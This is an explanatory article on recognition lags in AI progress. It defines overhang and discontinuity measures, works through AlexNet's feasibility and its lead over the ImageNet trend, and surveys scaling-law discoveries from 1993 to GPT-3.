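# Recognition lags in AI: delays between a capability becoming feasible and developers and investors acting on it

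## What a recognition lag is and how a jump is told from a ramp

A recognition lag is the time from when an artificial intelligence (AI) capability becomes feasible to when capable developers or investors commit resources to building it. A capability is feasible when somebody could build it with existing money, chips, data and methods. These resources keep improving during the lag as chips get cheaper and data accumulates, so the people who eventually build the capability start with more than the first people who could have built it.

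A late start may lead to a jump, a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. It may also lead to a ramp, a lasting rise in the rate of progress with no single step far ahead of the last. The difference matters to anyone who has to prepare for more capable systems, because a jump leaves much less time than a ramp to watch the early steps. The research group AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), argues that advanced AI would be more likely to surprise people, shift power and prove dangerous if it arrived in a large jump.

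### Networks, training and chips

Almost every AI system that raises this question today is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Numbers representing an image or a sentence enter the network, each layer transforms them, and the last layer gives an answer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's answers with the right ones across a very large set of examples and changes the weights slightly to shrink the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, the early layers of an image network may come to pick out edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

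A language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting the next word or word fragment. It writes by making such predictions one after another.

A training run is one complete attempt to train a network. For a leading model, the main stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), a type of arithmetic operation, that the run uses. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 16,000 years to do that many, while a hundred thousand such chips working together without a pause would take about two months.

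Graphics chips (GPUs) matter because most of these operations are simple, nearly identical and independent of one another. An ordinary processor works through a few at a time. Engineers designed graphics chips to compute many points of a screen at once, and the same design suits the arithmetic of a neural network. A known method can therefore be impractical for years because the arithmetic costs too much, then become practical without anyone having a new idea. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If that rate held for five years, the same budget would buy about seven times the compute.

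Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth in compute therefore came from people deciding to spend more, rather than from cheaper chips, so the timing of those decisions matters a lot.

### Slack and overhang

Slack is the gap between what existing resources and methods would allow and what anyone has built. An overhang is slack large enough that using it would markedly increase capability. In the simplest case, developers have been able to build a powerful system for quite some time, but nobody realised it was possible. When somebody does realise and builds it, the system is far more capable than people expected. People worried about this in 2020, after OpenAI had built the language model GPT-3. They forecast projects a hundred times larger, but these did not follow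 within months.

Writers on AI also use "overhang" for situations in which something other than recognition is missing. *Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, uses it for a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful systems already exist by the time somebody writes the software. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, uses it for cases where new algorithms exploit existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a five-year government ban on all AI progress, during which chips improve, so that developers can train with much more compute as soon as the ban ends.

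None of these is a recognition lag, in which a method exists and the law allows it, but those who could pay for it do not. An algorithm that nobody has invented is not slack, because nobody could have chosen to use it, and a ban stops people who already know what they could build.

Chips held by others are a more doubtful kind of slack, because they are not necessarily idle and somebody has to give up another use for them. Epoch AI points out that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the top AI developers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand their own compute faster than the world total has grown. A developer that wins investors' confidence can thus grow for a while by taking over existing capacity. Once the top developers hold most of that capacity, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make chips.

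### Five dates

A delay in AI usually mixes several kinds of waiting. Five dates help to pull them apart.

| Date | What happens | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | A capable actor could build the system with existing money, chips, data and methods | Prices, chip supply, datasets and published methods of the time |
| Demonstrated | Somebody shows a working result, often a small one | Papers, contests, product launches |
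| Recognised | An actor able to build at full scale grasps what the result implies | Internal messages, plans and forecasts from the time |
| Funded | That actor commits money, staff and chips | Budgets, contracts, hiring |
| Delivered | A working system exists | Test results, training records, announcements |

The recognition lag is the time between a capability becoming feasible and a developer or investor funding it. The date of recognition divides this lag into the time before they see the point of pursuing the capability and the time they then hesitate before funding it. Build lag is the time from funding to a working system. Release lag is any further time the developer holds back the finished system.

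Suppose a system became feasible in 2001 and a university group demonstrated a small version in 2003. A large company recognized its value in 2006, funded it in 2007, had it working in 2009 and released it to customers in 2010. The recognition lag is six years (2001 to 2007), the build lag is two (2007 to 2009) and the release lag is one (2009 to 2010). A historian who looked only at the university's version and the company's launch would see a delay of seven years and might attribute all of it to poor judgment.

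Build lag can be long even when developers and investors understand a capability quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. It also argues on economic grounds that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A company that needs a new data centre and then trains a model for nine months can therefore take almost three years to get from decision to model.

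Release lag means that a capability can exist before the public can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025, while the public had no access to it. Anyone who dated that capability by what customers could use would have dated it too late.

Infeasibility moves the first date later. If the chips of the time were too slow, or the data did not exist, an idea published decades earlier has no recognition lag until the missing ingredient arrives. A capability can also be feasible without being worth building. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) describes the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War that fired shells about 25 miles up when the previous record was about 1 mile. On one explanation, such a gun had been feasible for some time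 but had not been worth the trouble. If so, the five dates would show a long recognition lag even though nobody had failed to recognise anything, so a long lag does not by itself prove that anyone made a mistake.

The dates also need not fall in this order. A small team may need money before it can demonstrate anything, and one firm may fund a project while its rivals still doubt it. Each set of dates therefore applies to a particular actor, and the industry is usually too broad to treat as a single actor.

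### Why the first date is the hardest to fix

Unlike the other four dates, the date a capability became feasible leaves no trace, because it concerns something that nobody did. Establishing it requires showing that a developer of the time had the money, that enough chips were for sale, that somebody could have gathered the data, and that the published methods would have worked at the required size. Only an attempt can really settle whether the methods would have worked.

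Later reconstructions are only partial evidence of a recognition lag. An engineer who rebuilds an old system today and gets a much better result within the limits of the old hardware has shown what those machines could do. But the engineer already knows which of many plausible adjustments to make. Researchers of the period would have had to find out by trial, at the prices of the day, and some trials would have looked like evidence against the whole approach.

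Hindsight also distorts the choice of examples. An approach that succeeded late looks obvious afterwards. Approaches that seemed just as promising but failed have no date when they became feasible, so they are left out of the comparison, along with the evidence they provide that waiting is often sensible.

A range is safer than a single year for dating when a capability became feasible. The range starts when the last necessary ingredient arrived and ends when the capability was demonstrated. For the hypothetical company above, if the last ingredient arrived in 2001, the range is 2001 to 2003 and the recognition lag is four to six years. The end date is certain only for a system of the size demonstrated. A small demonstration does not prove that a version a thousand times larger would have worked, which is often the point in dispute for large language models.

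### Measuring a jump in years

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on how fast progress was before it. AI Impacts, in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, therefore expresses the size of an advance in years:

years ahead = (gain since the last record ÷ previous gain per year) − years since the last record

If the best score on a test has been rising 2 points a year and then rises 10 points in one year, it has made five years of progress at the old rate in a single year, which puts it four years ahead of trend. AI Impacts calls a lead of at least 10 years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large". The score would have had to rise 22 points that year to count as substantial.

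The answer depends on the curve the analyst draws through the earlier points. If the scores before the advance were 20, 22, 24 and 26, a straight line through them gives the lead of four years, but a curve of steady percentage growth, at about 9% a year, gives a lead of only 2.7 years. AI Impacts leaves such choices to the researcher's judgment. It reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from an established trend, and it does not score a point that has fewer than two earlier points to compare it with. Many AI tests are too new to show much of a trend.

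In a ramp the slope changes and no single point stands out. The table continues the same invented test in three ways.

| Year | Old trend continues | Jump | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 4 | 28 | 36 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 38 | 34 |
| 6 | 32 | 40 | 38 |
| 7 | 34 | 42 | 42 |

By year 7 the jump and the ramp have reached the same score, four years ahead of the old line. But no step in the ramp was more than one year ahead of the trend in the scores before it. AI Impacts starts a new trend at the next point after two unusually fast points in a row, so from year 6 the ramp's steps count as ordinary progress. If both rates hold after year 7, the ramp's score will rise above the jump's.

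A recent change in AI has this shape. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year on it since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. Over two years, the faster rate puts the best models 16 points further ahead, which is about 2.7 years of progress at the slower rate.

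The measure's thresholds are very demanding in fields like AI, where progress is already fast. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a run that came one year after the last record would be ten years ahead of the trend only if it used about 49 million times as much compute as that record. A very important advance can fall far short of that.

The measure also subtracts the time that has passed, so a late return to the old trend scores zero. If the invented test had stuck at 26 for four years and reached 36 in the fifth, the lead would be zero, because five years of progress had taken five years. AI Impacts intends this result. But an analyst who entered each flat year as a separate point and averaged over all of them would find a lead of nearly eleven years from the same data. A long recognition lag could produce this pattern, and people living through the fifth year would find the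 change sudden whatever lead the formula gave. Both the distance from the long-run trend and the size of the step are therefore worth recording.

A longer recognition lag might make a jump more likely, or it might only make the ramp that follows steeper. A jump is plausible because slack builds up while people wait, and the first serious effort can use it all at once. Grace observes that nuclear weapons seem to have become conceivable only after they were already well worth pursuing on a huge scale. But developers who are unsure of a method tend to pay for a modest test before an expensive one, and construction spreads the spending over years. The two outcomes can also occur together, as they often did in the technologies that Grace examined. If longer lags make jumps more likely, the first fully funded system after a long wait should be further above the earlier trend than the first one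 after a short wait. If they only steepen the ramp, those first systems should be close to the earlier trend, and progress should then be faster after the longer waits.

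## Convolutional networks before and after AlexNet, 1989 to 2015

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, had neural networks reading handwritten digits in 1989. Most computer vision researchers took up networks of the same kind only after October 2012, when a much larger one called AlexNet had won an image-labelling contest by a wide margin. How much of this 23-year gap was a recognition lag depends on when somebody could first have built the larger network, and so on the price of chips and labelled pictures.

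### How a convolutional network works

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. If every unit in a network's first layer connects to every number, each unit needs 120,000 weights for a picture of 200 by 200 pixels. A unit that learned to detect an edge in one corner would not detect the same edge in another corner.

A convolutional network uses small filters instead. A filter covering 5 by 5 pixels has only 75 weights. The network places it over one patch of the picture, multiplies each number in the patch by the matching weight and adds up the results. The total is high where the patch resembles the pattern that the filter has learned, such as a vertical edge. The network then moves the filter along and repeats the sum with the same weights, until it has a map of where the pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters and produces many maps. The network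 often then shrinks the maps by keeping only the highest value in each small block. This step, called max-pooling, makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. Filters in the next layer work on the maps rather than the picture, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. The last layers turn the final maps into a score for each category.

The network learns these filters through backpropagation instead of having people design them by hand. Backpropagation starts from the error in the last layer and works backwards, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the answer. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the method in 1986, though they were not the first to find it.

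Reusing the same weights saves memory but still requires a lot of arithmetic. The filter above has about 38,000 positions on the picture, so applying it across the whole picture takes almost 3 million multiplications. A large network has hundreds of filters and goes through more than a million pictures many times. Graphics chips can do many of these multiplications at once.

### Cheque readers and the turn to other methods

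LeCun moved to Bell Labs in 1988, and by the mid-1990s banks were using convolutional networks to process cheques. At one point the networks read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a survey of the field, notes that cash machines also used such systems widely. A company and its customers had therefore recognised what small convolutional networks could do, and had paid for them.

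The networks of the 1990s did badly on larger and more complex pictures. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. In computer vision, these usually worked on features designed by people, such as summaries of the directions of edges around a point. One student who took an AI course at Princeton in 2008, and later described it in Understanding AI, came away with the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

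That was a reasonable reading of the results at the time. Support vector machines did better on the datasets researchers had, and no one had shown that a much larger network would outperform them.

### Graphics chips and labelled pictures

Graphics chips became usable first. Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues ran convolutional networks on them in 2006. That year Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, announced CUDA, a system that let programmers use them for calculations unrelated to graphics. Nvidia released CUDA fully in 2007, but few people wanted it. Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, and CUDA downloads declined for three years after 2009.

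A few neural network researchers did see the use of graphics chips. Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng trained large networks on them in 2009. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto used them to train a network to recognise speech that year, and Hinton told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards. Nvidia refused when he asked for a free one. But in a discussion transcribed by The Singju Post, Bill Dally of Nvidia recalled a breakfast in 2010 and a repeated experiment, probably in 2011. He said the experiment's results convinced him that Nvidia should build its chips for deep learning (training networks with many layers).

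In 2011 Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland published a fast max-pooling convolutional network that ran on graphics chips. According to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), it won a contest in recognising traffic signs, with half the error rate of the human participants and a sixth that of the best non-neural method. Schmidhuber wrote that history and has an interest in his laboratory's priority, but Hsu, a museum curator, also credits the network with winning four image contests in 2011 in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025). The datasets were small, and the wins did not change the direction of computer vision. Schmidhuber conceded in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that traffic signs are a highly restricted domain and that children remained much better at recognising patterns in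 general.

Large sets of labelled pictures came later than the chips. Fei-Fei Li began work on ImageNet after arriving at Princeton in January 2007. Li's previous dataset had 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, while ImageNet was to cover some 22,000 categories. Li and a graduate student, Jia Deng, calculated that student helpers would take more than 18 years to select and label the pictures. They finished in about two years by hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that had opened a couple of years earlier. Three people checked each of the 14 million pictures. The work strained the laboratory's budget, and a mentor told Li the idea went much too far. When Li's team presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, the organisers gave it a poster rather than a talk.

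Li then turned part of the dataset into an annual contest. Entrants received about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, and their programs had to label new pictures. A program could name five categories for each picture, and the judges counted an error only if all five were wrong. Eleven teams took part in 2010 and four in 2011. Teams using support vector machines won both years.

### AlexNet

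In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student of Hinton's, persuaded his fellow student Alex Krizhevsky to train a convolutional network on ImageNet. Sutskever believed that networks would improve with more data. Krizhevsky had already written code to run such networks on Nvidia graphics cards, and he extended it to use two cards at once. Hsu recounts that Krizhevsky kept the computer in his bedroom at the family home and spent the next year adjusting the network and retraining it. The final version took five to six days to train.

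AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, and the largest difference was size. LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. At that size, the network tended to memorise its training pictures, even though there were more than a million of them. The team reduced this problem partly with dropout, a new technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them.

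AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' report, estimates the sampling uncertainty in each score at no more than half a percentage point, so chance in the selection of test images cannot explain the gap. A version of AlexNet trained on additional ImageNet images reached 15.3%.

### When somebody could first have built it

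Krizhevsky's computer would have cost perhaps $1,500, including two cards with a launch price of about $500 each. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* gives figures for a rough estimate of what the same speed would have cost earlier. The arithmetic needed to train a leading language model of 2026 would have cost about 9 × 10²¹ dollars on ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, and about 12 billion dollars on Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012. On average over those 66 years, a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much arithmetic each year as the year before.

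Before 2007, graphics chips were hard to program for anything but graphics, so ordinary processors are a fairer basis for the earlier years. AlexNet's graphics cards were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor, according to Understanding AI. The table assumes that 200 processors at $500 each could have replaced them in 2012, and multiplies the cost by 1.5 for each earlier year.

| Year | Cost with graphics chips | Cost with ordinary processors |
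|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1,500 | $100,000 |
| 2009 | $5,000 | $340,000 |
| 2007 | $11,000 | $760,000 |
| 2002 | not practical | $6 million |
| 1998 | not practical | $30 million |
| 1989 | not practical | $1 billion |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low, since chips did not improve at a steady pace and hundreds of linked processors lose some of their combined speed. They are still accurate enough to rule out 1989. In 1998 a government could have bought the machine, though the purchase would have been hard to justify for a method that had failed on large pictures. A big technology company could have afforded it a few years later, and a university group from about 2007. Borrowing a supercomputer for a week would never have been enough, because Krizhevsky needed about a year of repeated training to find settings that worked.

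It is harder to say when the labelled pictures became feasible, because they were missing partly for lack of interest. The contest's training set was less than a tenth of ImageNet. At the rate Li and Deng calculated for student helpers, a set that size would have taken the students about 20 months without Mechanical Turk. The pictures had to be online and searchable, so the earliest practical date is the early 2000s. Someone convinced of the value of a million labelled pictures could have had them well before 2009, but hardly anyone was convinced. Li recalls that before ImageNet people "did not believe in data".

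The lag depends on the actor. A university group that waited for others to supply the data could have started in 2009. The Toronto students started in 2011, so their recognition lag was two years and their build lag was one. A group that could have collected its own pictures could have started in about 2007, which makes the recognition lag four years. For a very rich company, the lag might be as long as ten years, if we generously assume that the company would have known what to build.

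### Neglect or missing ingredients

Some people go further and argue that companies ignored a cheap opportunity for years or even decades. In their view, countless firms could have afforded to build something like AlexNet and beaten their competitors, yet no researcher cared enough to try until the price fell to around a thousand dollars. The essayist gwern explains the delay more carefully in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. With the right techniques, researchers could have built an impressive prototype on an existing supercomputer years earlier, which would have justified further investment. But they could find those techniques only by running many prototypes that failed, and no one would pay for a supercomputer to do that, so progress had to wait until failures cost almost nothing.

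The essay also explains why neural networks lost to other methods for so long. When computers are slow and datasets small, a researcher gets better results by building human knowledge into a program than by letting a general network learn everything. The most general method therefore looks worst in the early years, so it attracts little research and continues to look bad. Meanwhile chips get cheaper, until a single graphics card is enough for a general network to beat the specialised methods.

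Others argue that there was little opportunity to miss. Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the early 1990s, and that even with a big enough supercomputer he would have had too few images. MIT FutureTech treats hardware efficiency as the main limit on AI until 2012, and cites Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that slow computers were keeping neural networks small. Their account is better evidence than a later reconstruction because they were writing at the time. *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, a forum post, finds no single change that would have brought AlexNet forward by ten years.

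The gwern essay grants that "the compute was not available" for an early breakthrough and rejects the idea that neural networks could have won in the 1970s. So the two sides disagree mostly about the years after 2000, when a large company could have afforded the machine but would not have known whether it would work. At least for anyone who had to decide before 2012, the cost should include the many failed trials, which makes the opportunity much more expensive than Krizhevsky's computer suggests.

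The ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 are the best evidence that some of the delay was still a failure of recognition. By 2010, CUDA was three years old, entrants could use the labelled images for free, and a method capable of winning was available to anyone who noticed it. But no one entered a deep neural network until Hinton's group did in 2012, the contest's third year. The evidence therefore seems to support a lag of two to four years rather than 23.

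### How far ahead of the trend AlexNet was

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies the years-of-progress measure to the ImageNet contest. The best error rates were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. On the raw figures, the error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in the year before AlexNet and by 9.4 points with AlexNet. The second drop equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since one year had passed, AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the trend.

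A straight line through raw error rates is a poor model, however, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is far easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, where every halving counts the same, and with the reciprocal of the error rate, where each halving counts more than the one before.

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years ahead |
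|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal | 0.0355 | 0.0388 | 0.0610 | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 5.7 |

AlexNet was about 3, 4 or 6 years ahead of the previous trend, depending on the scale. Using the version with a 15.3% error rate raises the 6-year figure only to about 7. AI Impacts concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years on any of the three scales.

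That conclusion rests on very little evidence. Two earlier results give only one rate of progress and can't show whether it was typical, and AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve entirely ambiguous. If the best team in 2011 had had an error rate of 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the lead would have been about 8 years on raw error, 10 on the logarithm and 14 on the reciprocal, and AlexNet would have counted as a substantial discontinuity on two of the three scales. Only four teams entered that year, so losing one of them could have made that much difference. The organisers also changed some of the categories between 2010 and 2011 and again before 2012, although they consider the results comparable because the contest stayed the same size.

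The best of the other 2012 entries had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. Without neural networks, the record would have improved by only 2 points between 2010 and 2012, or 1 point a year. At that pace, it would have taken almost ten years to gain the 9.8 points by which AlexNet beat its nearest rival. This calculation benefits from hindsight and rests on as few years as the previous one, but it is closer to what people in the field experienced, since the methods they were using had almost stopped improving.

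### What followed

Krizhevsky presented the results in Florence in October 2012. Hsu reports that experienced vision researchers were not convinced, though LeCun, who was there, called it a turning point. The doubts did not last long. According to the organisers, the 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three contests together, and the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. In 2014 they counted 36 teams, almost all of which used such networks.

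| Year | Best error rate | Points gained | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |

For comparison, the better of two trained people who took the test had an error rate of 5.1%. AI Impacts tested untrained volunteers and found a median error rate of 19% (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range*, 2020). On this narrow task, which rewards knowing 120 breeds of dog, programs went from worse than the median untrained volunteer to better than both trained people between 2011 and 2015.

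Companies reacted even faster than academics. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up a company, DNNresearch, hoping that a large firm would buy it to hire them. Hinton auctioned it in December 2012, two months after the presentation in Florence. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then an independent AI company, according to a blog run by the manufacturer 3M. Google won with a bid of $44 million. The University of Toronto announced the purchase the following March in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). In December 2013 Facebook announced that LeCun would lead its new research centre, according to the blog Marginally Interesting (2014).

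Microsoft, one of the bidders, had already built a speech recognition system on deep networks in 2011, and Hinton's group had been showing good results in speech since 2009. AlexNet added a result on a large public test that competitors could not explain away. The four-way auction followed only two months after that result, so most of the lag in this case came before the demonstration.

Whether AlexNet was a jump depends on the measure. In percentage points, the 2012 gain was about twice that of any later year. By the share of remaining errors removed, 2012 marks the start of faster progress, and the gains in 2014 and 2015 were larger. AlexNet was not a jump under the strict definition, which sets a threshold of ten years. The record is best described as a sizeable gain in 2012 followed by rapid improvement.

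Much of the growth in computing power after AlexNet came from increased spending. AlexNet used about as much computing power as its two student developers could manage. Their graphics cards' memory and the training time they would tolerate limited the network's size, and they expected faster chips and more data to improve its results. Companies could afford far more computing power but took years to use it. Peter Norvig of Google told MIT Technology Review that the company had attracted Hinton with an offer to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. MIT FutureTech estimates that the compute used for notable models grew about 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and 4.3-fold a year afterwards. At the faster rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

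## Researchers' doubts about the scaling hypothesis, 2017 to 2021

After AlexNet, companies could afford to train much larger networks than two students could, but they had little idea how much better a larger network would be. A scaling law helps to estimate this with a formula that gives a network's error as a smooth function of its size, training data or training compute. Researchers found such regularities at least four times between 1993 and 2020, but a much larger model followed quickly only after the fourth.

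### How a scaling law works

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). Its loss, a measure of its error, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20 for the right token. No model can reach a loss of zero, because human writing is partly unpredictable.

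Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Most of the authors worked at OpenAI. Their models were Transformers, a network design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017. The loss followed this formula:

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

C is the training compute, assuming the model is the best size for that amount, and C₀ is a constant that depends on how researchers divide text into tokens. Similar formulas hold for the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) and the number of training tokens (exponent 0.095), as long as nothing else is in short supply.

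Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a 5% reduction. A hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 21%. That increase would lower a model's loss from 3 to about 2.4 and raise its typical probability for the right token from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 11.

The formula is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Kaplan and colleagues found that it held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. They also found that the network's shape had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models, with about five times the parameters and twice the data for every tenfold increase in compute.

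The formula summarises measurements, and nobody had derived it from a theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a constant for the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and treats the slope as valid only under the conditions in which it was measured. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their own formulas had to fail eventually. Because they advised increasing data only slowly as compute grew, the compute formula at some point predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. They put that point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ operations, and warned that the estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

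### Earlier discoveries of the same regularity

Researchers at Bell Labs, where LeCun built his digit readers, were already extrapolating such curves in 1993. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, described the error of a trained program as

error = a + b ÷ n^α

where n is the number of training examples, a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b and α determine how fast the rest disappears. They had a new version of LeCun's network with more feature maps, and wanted to know whether it deserved three weeks of training on 60,000 digits. From shorter runs on up to 12,000 digits, they predicted that it would make less than half as many errors as the old network. The full run agreed well with the prediction.

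They presented the method as a way to save computing time by dropping poor candidates early. It could also have estimated the benefit of a much larger collection of digits, but they extrapolated only to the size of the database they already had.

Banko and Brill (2001) of Microsoft Research pointed out in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* that researchers still tuned and compared their language methods on a million words or fewer, while hundreds of billions were available online. They tested five kinds of program on choosing between words that people confuse, such as "weather" and "whether". The programs learned from up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task.

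*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, by Banko and Brill, reports that accuracy was still rising at a billion words of training text, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text. The worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. A very simple program that was among the best at a million words was the worst at a billion. An earlier curve that stopped at a million words had seemed to be flattening out. Small experiments had therefore misled researchers about the value of more data and which method to prefer.

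The field had good reasons not to switch immediately to billion-word collections. Choosing between confusable words is unusual because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. For most other tasks, people had to label the text by hand, and Banko and Brill calculated that checking the grammatical labels of a billion words would cost $15 million. They also examined a sample of the remaining errors and judged that more data could not fix 42% of them, because the programs looked only at nearby words. A year later, Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words did not give stable estimates of how often some words occur, and concluded that better statistical models were also necessary.

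Predicting the next word needs no hand labelling, so language models could in principle train on all the text online. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu used about 50 years of graphics chip time to measure how models improved with more data. In translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, the error fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as the training data grew. Better network designs lowered the line without making it steeper.

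The slope varied greatly between tasks. The table's last column shows what each published exponent would mean if the line continued far enough.

| Source | Task | What increases | Exponent | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Image recognition | Training data | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Hestness and colleagues | Speech recognition | Training data | 0.299 | 10 times |
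| Hestness and colleagues | Translation | Training data | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Hestness and colleagues | Predicting words | Training data | 0.066 | 36,000 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Predicting tokens | Training data | 0.095 | 1,500 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Predicting tokens | Parameters | 0.076 | 9,000 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Predicting tokens | Compute | 0.050 | 1 million times |

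The rows use different measures of error, so halving the error in one is not comparable to halving it in another. Still, these numbers would have made language look like the least promising area for scaling in 2017. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. They recommended larger datasets and faster chips as a safer complement to the search for new designs, but they also saw immense potential in any discovery that made the slope for language steeper.

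Kaplan and colleagues found a similarly shallow slope but were much more optimistic about it. They could also act on their findings. In May 2020, four months after their paper, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was 117 times larger than GPT-2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of models as large as GPT-3 to Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour size over data.

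### What the scaling hypothesis adds

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks keep gaining new abilities as researchers enlarge them and train them with more data and compute. It goes further than a scaling law, which predicts only a model's loss. In the strong form stated in gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, researchers need only find a design that they can enlarge. Ever more sophisticated behaviour will then emerge, because that is the easiest way for the network to do well on many different problems.

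The essay names Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, and Dario Amodei as believers at OpenAI. Sutskever said that the ideas behind neural networks had existed all along, but researchers had lacked data, computing power and finally "conviction" that the combination would work. The essay's author had been highly sceptical of such views since 2004, and even in 2020 had expected gains to start running out at around 100 billion parameters.

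Richard Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning, had made a broader argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) quotes its central claim, that general methods which exploit computing power are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Sutton's claim does not specify when these methods will prevail or how much they will cost. A researcher could accept it and still think that predicting the next word was the wrong general method.

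The gwern essay explains why predicting text might be enough. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits of information to correct each guess. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. Near that level, the remaining mistakes are rare and difficult to avoid, such as forgetting that someone in a story has died. A model that chose "he" or "she" at random for a woman named a few words earlier would need less than 0.02 extra bits per character, though every reader would notice the mistake. If the essay is right, the last small reductions require most of what people call reasoning.

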